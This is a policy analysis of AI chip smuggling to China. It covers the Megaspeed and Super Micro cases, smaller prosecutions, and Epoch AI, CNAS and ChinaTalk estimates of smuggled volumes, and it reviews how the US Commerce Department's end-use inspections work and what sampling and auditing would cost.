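Unlike the other two cases, the Megaspeed case began with an import total. Journalists found from trade records that the company had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that this made Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia products in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg put the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at 136,000 or more. About 86,000 had been catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, which left at least 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for.

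Smuggling would explain the gap, but so would several ordinary circumstances. Megaspeed might have had chips in storage or at sites missing from the catalogue, or it might have resold some within the region, which could still have required a licence. Storage is more plausible given the timing, since Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before mid-May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply. A data-centre company that wanted to avoid the rule had as much reason to hurry as a smuggler, and it might have needed many months to install that much equipment. A count of serial numbers at every site and warehouse could decide between these explanations, but neither government has published one.

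Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, but neither company's statement explains the difference between the two totals.

Megaspeed, formerly called 7Road International, grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Crypto News Navigator describes a separate Chinese company that used the same branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia, and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. This evidence makes it more likely that people in China were using the chips, but they could have done so by renting computing time in Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data-centre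 capacity serves the Chinese market.

Some of the sales might have been unlawful even if all 136,000 chips were still in Southeast Asia, because suppliers needed a licence if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. C4ADS found a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. In a letter, the Republican senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). However, a spin-off's former owner may no longer be its parent, and the published evidence does not show who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

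Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department in October 2025 asking it to look into Megaspeed, but the department says it had already opened an investigation in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for possible semiconductor diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments published this chronology in November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

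Investigators had identified Megaspeed in 2024, but the request for records came in the same month its buying rush ended, and the sales ban came a month later. By then Megaspeed had most of the chips. An earlier ban would have prevented it from getting them, but officials would have had to act on a suspicion. The reported imports span four years, so the investigation began at least one year, and possibly two, after the first of them.

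Singapore police investigated Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence of an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Police are still investigating the company and six other people. The Singapore authorities had sought information about Super Micro, and complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in 2025. Super Micro appears in all three cases, twice as a supplier to the buyers under suspicion and once as a firm investigators wanted to know more about.

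In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned for eleven days over affairs, including one with Huang, and the scandal put pressure on Washington to act against Megaspeed. On 23 November BIS announced it was adding the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply them.

A listing requires much less evidence than a conviction. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, wording that covers future conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS does not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so its main effect may be on other suppliers of American goods.

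The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken its laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister had said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or foreign request. But three days later the ministry said it had not cleared either company and was checking with customs whether any imported chips had since left the country. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there had been no indication that they had. If customs can trace the shipments, Malaysia may be able to answer the question that Bloomberg's count left open.

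### Smaller prosecutions

Smaller cases have moved faster through the courts. In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. Both were part of a network that American authorities broke up in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation announced that December. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a review of recent cases by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, puts the network's exports to mainland China and Hong Kong at $160 million or more. That is less than a third of the value that allegedly left Company-1 in a few weeks, but in this case the organisers, as well as a helper, have admitted guilt.

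In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an attempt to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a hardware company in California. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the three used a front company in Thailand. The Justice Department says they "sought" the chips, so the case may show more about how smugglers approach a seller than about chips that reached China.

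Four people living in the United States, two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, face a similar conspiracy charge in Florida, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Press reports contain further accusations with less support. Tom's Hardware mentions a claim that DeepSeek set up data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then had the chips shipped onward, but it cites no charges or court findings to support this.

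### Shipments traced through public records

C4ADS looked for diversion in trade data from Southeast Asia, without access to police files or company emails. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 per shipment.

C4ADS's three-year total is under 3 per cent of what US prosecutors say left Company-1 between late April and mid-May 2025, largely because C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents mentioned explicitly. It could find a trader who declared Nvidia GPUs by name, but would miss servers that left in unmarked boxes under a vague description. C4ADS reasonably says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips, but the 50 shipments it found can't be used to calculate how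 many it missed.

The group also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 for chips that had reached China. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were usually a small part of a contract worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Such purchase records can identify an end user, but they do not show which hub, if any, the chips passed through.

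## Estimating how many AI chips reach China

The 50 shipments that C4ADS found and the servers named in court cases are only the detected part of the trade. The rest is harder to estimate for AI chips than for the parts in Russian weapons. Ukrainian soldiers could recover those parts, but nobody in China has a similar reason to expose smuggled chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

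Researchers have instead estimated the flow from its two ends. One method starts with the chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains and scales them up for undetected cases:

chips smuggled = chips in known allegations × share of allegations that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

The other starts with the market inside China:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips sold by each ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers

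The two methods should give similar answers, because every smuggled chip has to leave one end of the route and arrive at the other. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses both and estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and the older A100 as about a third, so the total depends on which models people smuggled as well as how many chips.

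### The known allegations

Epoch AI lists twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000) make up 89 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on two unproven allegations. Another 15,600 come from the Singapore fraud cases, although prosecutors there did not allege in the charges that those servers went to China.

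Epoch AI allows for these doubts in two ways. It discounts all the allegations, assuming that about 80 per cent of the reported quantity is right, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It also gives individual cases their own ranges. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, because most of them did, according to the indictment. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips.

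### The detection rate

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has come to light, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI puts the median at about 25 per cent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The note is probably closer to what the model used. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve common in such models, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 for 10 and 60 but 28.3 for 10 and 80.

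Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into other hidden offences, which estimated that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling. A customs officer who misses a parcel of drugs may never learn of it, whereas investigators who catch a chip smuggler can search years of invoices and uncover earlier sales. This is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than in the drug trade, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is 15 per cent or 50. The rate is probably also higher for large schemes than for small ones.

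Multiplying the medians gives

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

This is far above the median of about 530,000 that Epoch AI gets from the diversion side. The simple calculation counts every server in the Super Micro case and every missing Megaspeed chip before applying the general discount. If we use the middle of Epoch AI's range for each, Super Micro falls to about 106,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed to about 55,000. The list then totals about 191,000, and the same calculation gives roughly 610,000. The remaining difference probably comes from similar doubts about the smaller cases and from the shapes of the ranges, because the median of a combined range can differ from the result of combining the medians.

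The table shows how the estimate changes with the detection rate. The middle column uses the simple calculation, and the right-hand column starts from the roughly 130,000 detected H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's median of 530,000 implies.

| Assumed detection rate | Simple calculation | Scaled to Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 220,000 |
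| 80% | 280,000 | 170,000 |

Low detection rates raise the estimated total much more than high ones lower it, so the upper end of Epoch AI's interval is far above the median.

A fixed detection rate also means that each new allegation raises the estimate. At a rate of 25 per cent, every additional 1,000 H100-equivalents alleged adds about 3,200 to the total. But a new prosecution may mean that investigators have become better at finding smugglers, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total might not change.

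### Counting sellers in China

Sellers of smuggled chips in China are easier to find than the people who divert the chips, because sellers need customers and, according to Epoch AI, Chinese law does not forbid the trade. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

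From such reports, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. If both ranges are lognormal, the middle values are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to 144,000. The full model gives a higher figure for 2024, partly because a few very large sellers can raise the total by more than many small ones lower it.

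For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reports counted them. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million.

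The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model multiplies two uncertain numbers and includes cases in which both are large.

### Combining the two results

To combine the methods, Epoch AI ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain input and record the results. It then averaged the draws from the two sides, giving more weight to the diversion side because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is nevertheless closer to the resale figure.

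Part of the rise from 530,000 to 660,000 comes from the averaging, because a few high values pull the averages up. For example, suppose each method gives 300, 500 or 1,000 with equal probability, so both have a median of 500. A result from one method can be paired with a result from the other in nine ways, and the median of the nine averages is 650.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one method is often offset by a low draw from the other. This narrowing is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale may include some from the Super Micro case. The interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow.

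### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 (90% interval) |
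|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents, from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers abroad. In the second, a cloud company acts as a front, orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 per cent of them. Three such companies that each bought 30,000 chips and diverted 60 per cent would send 54,000 to China. CNAS gave a 75 per cent chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both did, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong. It expected its numbers to understate the difficulty of smuggling, because it had focused on how large schemes might succeed.

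CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be about 98,000 chips. CNAS warned that some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may also advertise the same goods. The total is therefore a poor estimate of the market's size, though the listings are good evidence that a market existed.

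ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS median, with each chip counted as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to only 103,000 H100-equivalents, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, similar to CNAS's. The median was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment became public and 312,000 afterwards.

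Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers and sales in the resale half of its model. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Super Micro case and the Financial Times report for 2025. If journalists in 2024 misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, all three estimates contain the error. The indictments, the main source CNAS did not have, carry the most weight in Epoch AI's diversion estimate.

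ChinaTalk also reports that a colleague who worked from the demand for computing reached almost the same total for all of China's AI compute, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, so the two totals would still be close if its smuggling estimate were halved. Repeated citation of the same estimate can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This is probably either ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate or Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, since it is close to both.

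### Newer evidence and Nvidia's objections

Customs records are the most useful addition since April. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because a trader has to hide the shipment from Malaysian and American officials but has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's entry for Super Micro, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips.

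This evidence does not depend on guesses about detection, but it has the usual weakness of mirror statistics. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. A server made in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. The customs category may also include servers without restricted chips.

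A newer allegation would raise the total considerably. Two people who know Alice Huang of Megaspeed told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Grunewald also worked on the CNAS estimate. If that is true and none of those chips are already on Epoch AI's list, all the allegations together would cover nearly 400,000 chips, or 85 per cent of Epoch AI's median count. Investigators would be expected to have found a far smaller share, so the real total would probably be higher. But it is unclear how far these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

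Other news suggests a lower estimate. Grunewald reports that Nvidia, after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many it had found there. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's allowance for Megaspeed should fall to almost nothing. That would lower the diversion estimate by roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, based on the middle of the allowance.

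Nvidia also disputes the overall importance of smuggling. It called the trade "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, after a security firm found 32 restricted chips on a Chinese state company's network. The firm could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia's description is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents if Nvidia meant the world's supply, since they were only about 3 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in China, including chips that China makes itself, so smuggled chips would be roughly a third of what China has.

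### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China. Its total excludes chips smuggled to other countries, and servers diverted to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia if they stay there. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. None of the estimates covers 2026.

The largest omission is computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. It based the estimate on known data-centre projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and used a multiplier to account for those it had not discovered. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August 2026.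 If smuggling became harder, some Chinese developers would presumably rent more, so the computing power available to them would fall by less than the amount lost from smuggling.

H100-equivalents also measure only a chip's peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, not its memory or condition. ChinaTalk notes that its total includes chips that may since have burned out, and that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips.

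None of the models estimates each hub's share of the diverted chips. The resale method doesn't cover routes, because a seller in Shenzhen may not know which country a server passed through. The diversion method names some intermediaries but applies one detection rate to all of them. Most of the computing power on Epoch AI's list allegedly went through Southeast Asia, where American investigators and journalists have searched the most. If they detected 40 per cent of the chips diverted through Malaysia and 5 per cent of those diverted through the UAE, they would know of 40,000 chips in Malaysia and 5,000 in the UAE even if 100,000 had passed through each.

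## Inspections at the declared destination

Through an end-use check, BIS can count the chips at the address where a buyer said it would install them, one buyer at a time. None of the estimates of smuggled chips starts from such counts. A visit can reveal that a server is missing even when all the documents are in order, but only if the inspector can tell whether the machine in the rack is the one on the invoice.

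### How BIS carries out a check

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose which sales to check. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, they search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, then submit their choices for approval. They can choose sales whether or not they needed a licence.

The specialists then notify the foreign government, the company or both. American officials have no right to enter a building in Malaysia, so the visit depends on the host government's consent and the buyer's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS begins the process of adding a buyer to the Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List if the obstruction lasts another 60 days.

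Export control officers, whom BIS stations at American embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. The officer asks to see the goods, collects evidence of how the buyer is using them, and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the rules and any licence. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another place or user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access, could not be found or could not account for the item.

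BIS does nothing more after a favourable rating. If the rating is unfavourable, the specialist should put the parties on BIS's internal watch list and open a lead for investigators. Unverified buyers also go on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate them for the public Unverified List. If the visit took place before BIS had decided on a licence application, BIS can refuse the licence.

In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned diversion to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the nearly 20 per cent that were not favourable as proof that checks work, but in most of these, officers simply could not verify the buyer. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to an entry on the Unverified List. A favourable rating does not prove that a buyer is honest, because a buyer who deceives the inspector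 also receives one.

The Entity List is the heavier sanction, and BIS has used it unevenly. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic critic of the current leadership, wrote that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked why there had been only four additions in 2026, so her count is not entirely consistent. BIS did list Megaspeed that November.

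### Officers, visits and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported 1,840 checks in 73 countries in its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September. Of these, 1,786 took place after delivery and only 54 were pre-license checks, although BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in the 2025 calendar year.

BIS can carry out a pre-license check only if somebody has applied for a license, and most sales of AI servers to Singapore and Malaysia did not require one before November 2026. The rule BIS introduced that month lets it visit buyers there, other than the exempt American companies, before they receive the goods.

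Officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 visits. Fortune (2024), reporting on a Senate investigation, put their number at 11 early in that fiscal year. If it stayed the same, each officer averaged almost 150 visits, or about three a week. In the earlier period the inspector general examined, BIS had 11 officers and one analyst in ten locations, and two agents based in the United States travelled to countries outside the officers' areas.

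About a tenth of the checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years were post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong (300 of 2,988). Checks related to Russia and Belarus, which can take place in any hub, made up nearly a quarter. Visiting traders in Turkey who are suspected of supplying Russia leaves officers less time to check data centres in Malaysia.

BIS has grown, but so have its responsibilities. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the bureau's annual funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, rising by $97 million, while funded posts increased from 403 to 585. Part of the new money went to an office that deals with the security of communications technology, not exports. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan and had last planned for the whole bureau in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed to produce a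 plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further to GAO's recommendations.

### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, so its counts have no sampling error. The auditors checked whether BIS made the visits and followed up on them, but did not assess how well it chose the targets.

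BIS's records still showed 99 of the verifications, or 15 per cent, as open. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of these. The goods were worth $1.75 million in total, and the public version of the audit redacts what they were. BIS told the auditors it had since flagged the buyers for closer scrutiny before any future exports.

The other 76 were overdue for closure. A specialist should send a favourable result to a supervisor within ten days of receiving it, and an unfavourable or unverified one within five. Half of the 76 had been open for less than a year, 30 for one to two years, and eight for longer, including two for more than four years. Because of the delays, specialists had not opened an investigative lead in five cases or put the parties on the watch list in 13. A company that failed a check could therefore apply for another licence without the watch list flagging it.

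BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case-management system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to open each record to find out. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, for routine monitoring and regular reports to the assistant secretary. It disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it blamed weaknesses on the previous administration.

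The auditors state that BIS verifies less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, and the actual share is far smaller. Exporters recorded about 9.35 million exports over the five years, and BIS approved one verification for every 14,600 exports, or 0.007 per cent. The yearly share peaked at 0.0125 per cent in fiscal year 2023, when the number of verifications rose from 62 to 238. The policy on obstructive governments took effect in the first week of the fiscal year and may have contributed to the rise, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that year.

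These percentages exaggerate the gap in coverage. When the inspector general used the same comparison in the audit on Russia, BIS reasonably objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be a better measure, but nobody has published that figure. The audit is also only indirect evidence about AI chips, because smugglers declare Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, so an officer in Beijing has no reason to look for them. But it does show that BIS sometimes failed to act on visits it had already made.

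### How many serial numbers to check

An inspector does not have to examine every server. Suppose a buyer has declared 1,000 servers at a site and a share *m* of them is missing. If the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 20 per cent of the declared servers are missing, each one an inspector picks at random has an 80 per cent chance of being present. The chance that ten picks are all present is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so an inspector who checks ten has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Detecting a smaller loss with the same confidence requires more checks.

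| Share missing | Chance that 10 picks find a gap | Picks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |

The formula treats the picks as independent. In practice an inspector would not pick the same server twice, which slightly reduces the number of picks needed. If 1 per cent of 1,000 servers are missing, 205 picks are enough. The number depends mainly on the share missing, not on the size of the site, so 45 picks would also be about right for 10,000 servers.

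Checking a random sample of servers at the declared destination makes large-scale diversion easy to detect in principle. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case went to China. If that is right, an inspector who tried to locate three of the 130, chosen at random, would have had about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers at random, takes them from the manufacturer's sales records rather than a list the buyer supplies, and gives the buyer little warning. If the buyer chooses which machines are checked, the inspector may learn nothing from ten checks about the other 990. A company with several weeks' notice can borrow servers or bring some back. Short notice is difficult when the inspector must ask the host government for permission, though a government could agree in advance to visits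 at a day's notice.

The inspector must also be able to trust the identity of each item. If a buyer replaces every missing server with a copy, and the inspector recognises a copy with probability *d*, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

If 20 per cent of the chips are missing and have been replaced with copies, and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of recognising each copy, checking ten chips at random will expose the substitution only 18 per cent of the time. If the inspector reads only the labels and the labels look right, the chance of recognising a copy, *d*, is zero, and checking more chips will not help.

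Confirming that a server is missing from the declared site does not prove it was diverted. It may be at a repair centre or another site, so the buyer should have a chance to produce it.

### The replicas in the Super Micro case

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants placed thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1, a Southeast Asian buyer, was supposedly storing its Super Micro servers. The real servers had allegedly gone to China. Super Micro's compliance team audited one warehouse in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

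Prosecutors say that Willy Sun, the outside broker, and an associate later relabelled some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. A surveillance camera recorded them. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that Sun later admitted charges including conspiring to defraud the US authorities and obstructing justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

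If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped, because even a complete count of boxes and labels would have matched the paperwork. The inspectors needed a test that a replica would fail. The simplest is to switch on a few randomly chosen servers and run a program on them. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and remote methods of location verification rely on this. Servers still in their boxes take longer to test, but an inspector can open some and examine the chips.

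A company that buys expensive AI servers normally wants them running, so an inspector who finds thousands still boxed in a warehouse months after delivery has reason to ask why. The buyer may be waiting for a data centre to open, which the inspector can check by visiting the building site and asking the electricity company about the connection.

The government check came about seven months after the April and May 2025 shipments that prosecutors have described in most detail. By then, an honest inspection could have exposed the buyer and prevented further sales, but it could not have recovered servers worth $510 million.

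### Checks by manufacturers and private auditors

A manufacturer has some advantages over BIS. It knows every serial number it has sold, its engineers can recognise a fake, and it can make inspections a condition of sale, so it does not need the host government to arrange them. It can also withhold repairs and future deliveries from a buyer who refuses. Nvidia has visited Megaspeed's warehouses. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia was tightening its checks last summer.

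But the manufacturer also loses a customer if an inspection goes badly, and its sales staff may try to influence the result. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team responded to Company-1's growing orders by holding back shipments and starting audits. Super Micro's co-founder, who denies the charges, and a manager in Taiwan allegedly worked to lift the holds. The manager is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

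The California broadcaster KION reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, and received photographs and videos instead of looking at the servers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people over exports of AI servers to China, including one employee of the chip designer Nvidia and two of the server maker Super Micro, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026).

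An outside inspection firm still has a conflict of interest if the seller or the buyer chooses and pays it. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work under licensing rules and can lose their licence. For AI servers, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, rotate them between customers, and require them to send their findings to BIS and the manufacturer at the same time. Banning buyers from giving auditors gifts or paying for their travel would cost almost nothing.

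The Senate investigators whom Fortune cites recommended periodic outside reviews of chip companies' export-control plans. These would test whether a company has suitable procedures. Super Micro already had a compliance team that held shipments and ordered audits, so reviewers would also need to repeat some of the physical checks. Companies may have to work out the details largely alone because, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

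### What more visits would cost

The Senate investigators also asked Congress to pay for more enforcement staff, and Congress has since provided money specifically for export control officers. BIS's annual report mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. Warren's letter says the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, but that figure covers the whole department.

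GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of what more officers would cost. If a $97 million increase doubled BIS's funding, the agency had about $194 million in 2024, or $330,000 for each funded post. If an officer abroad costs twice as much, because of housing, travel and embassy charges, eleven more would cost about $7.3 million a year. At the recent pace, they could make some 1,600 more visits, at about $4,500 each. The annual cost would be 1.4 per cent of the value of the servers that allegedly left Company-1 in a few weeks.

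BIS could also choose some of its visits at random. Targeted checks are more likely to find a violation, but they reveal little about buyers who raise no suspicion, who may include careful front companies. Random checks would give every buyer some chance of being visited and would help BIS estimate how common diversion is. If BIS visited 100 randomly chosen buyers and found no gaps, and its checks were reliable, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all buyers had one.

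The number of random visits needed to deter a smuggler depends on what the smuggler stands to lose. In the earlier invented example, a trader gained $100,000 on each server and faced a penalty of $480,000. An inspector who comes after the resale cannot seize the goods, so the trader loses only the penalty. Diversion is then unprofitable if the chance of being caught exceeds 100,000 ÷ 480,000, or 21 per cent. If each visit has an 89 per cent chance of detecting that servers are missing, BIS would have to visit about 23 per cent of buyers. For 500 buyers, that is 117 visits, costing roughly $530,000 at $4,500 each.

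The real cost would be higher, because testing servers in a large data centre takes longer than an average check. The calculation also assumes that the authorities can collect the penalty.

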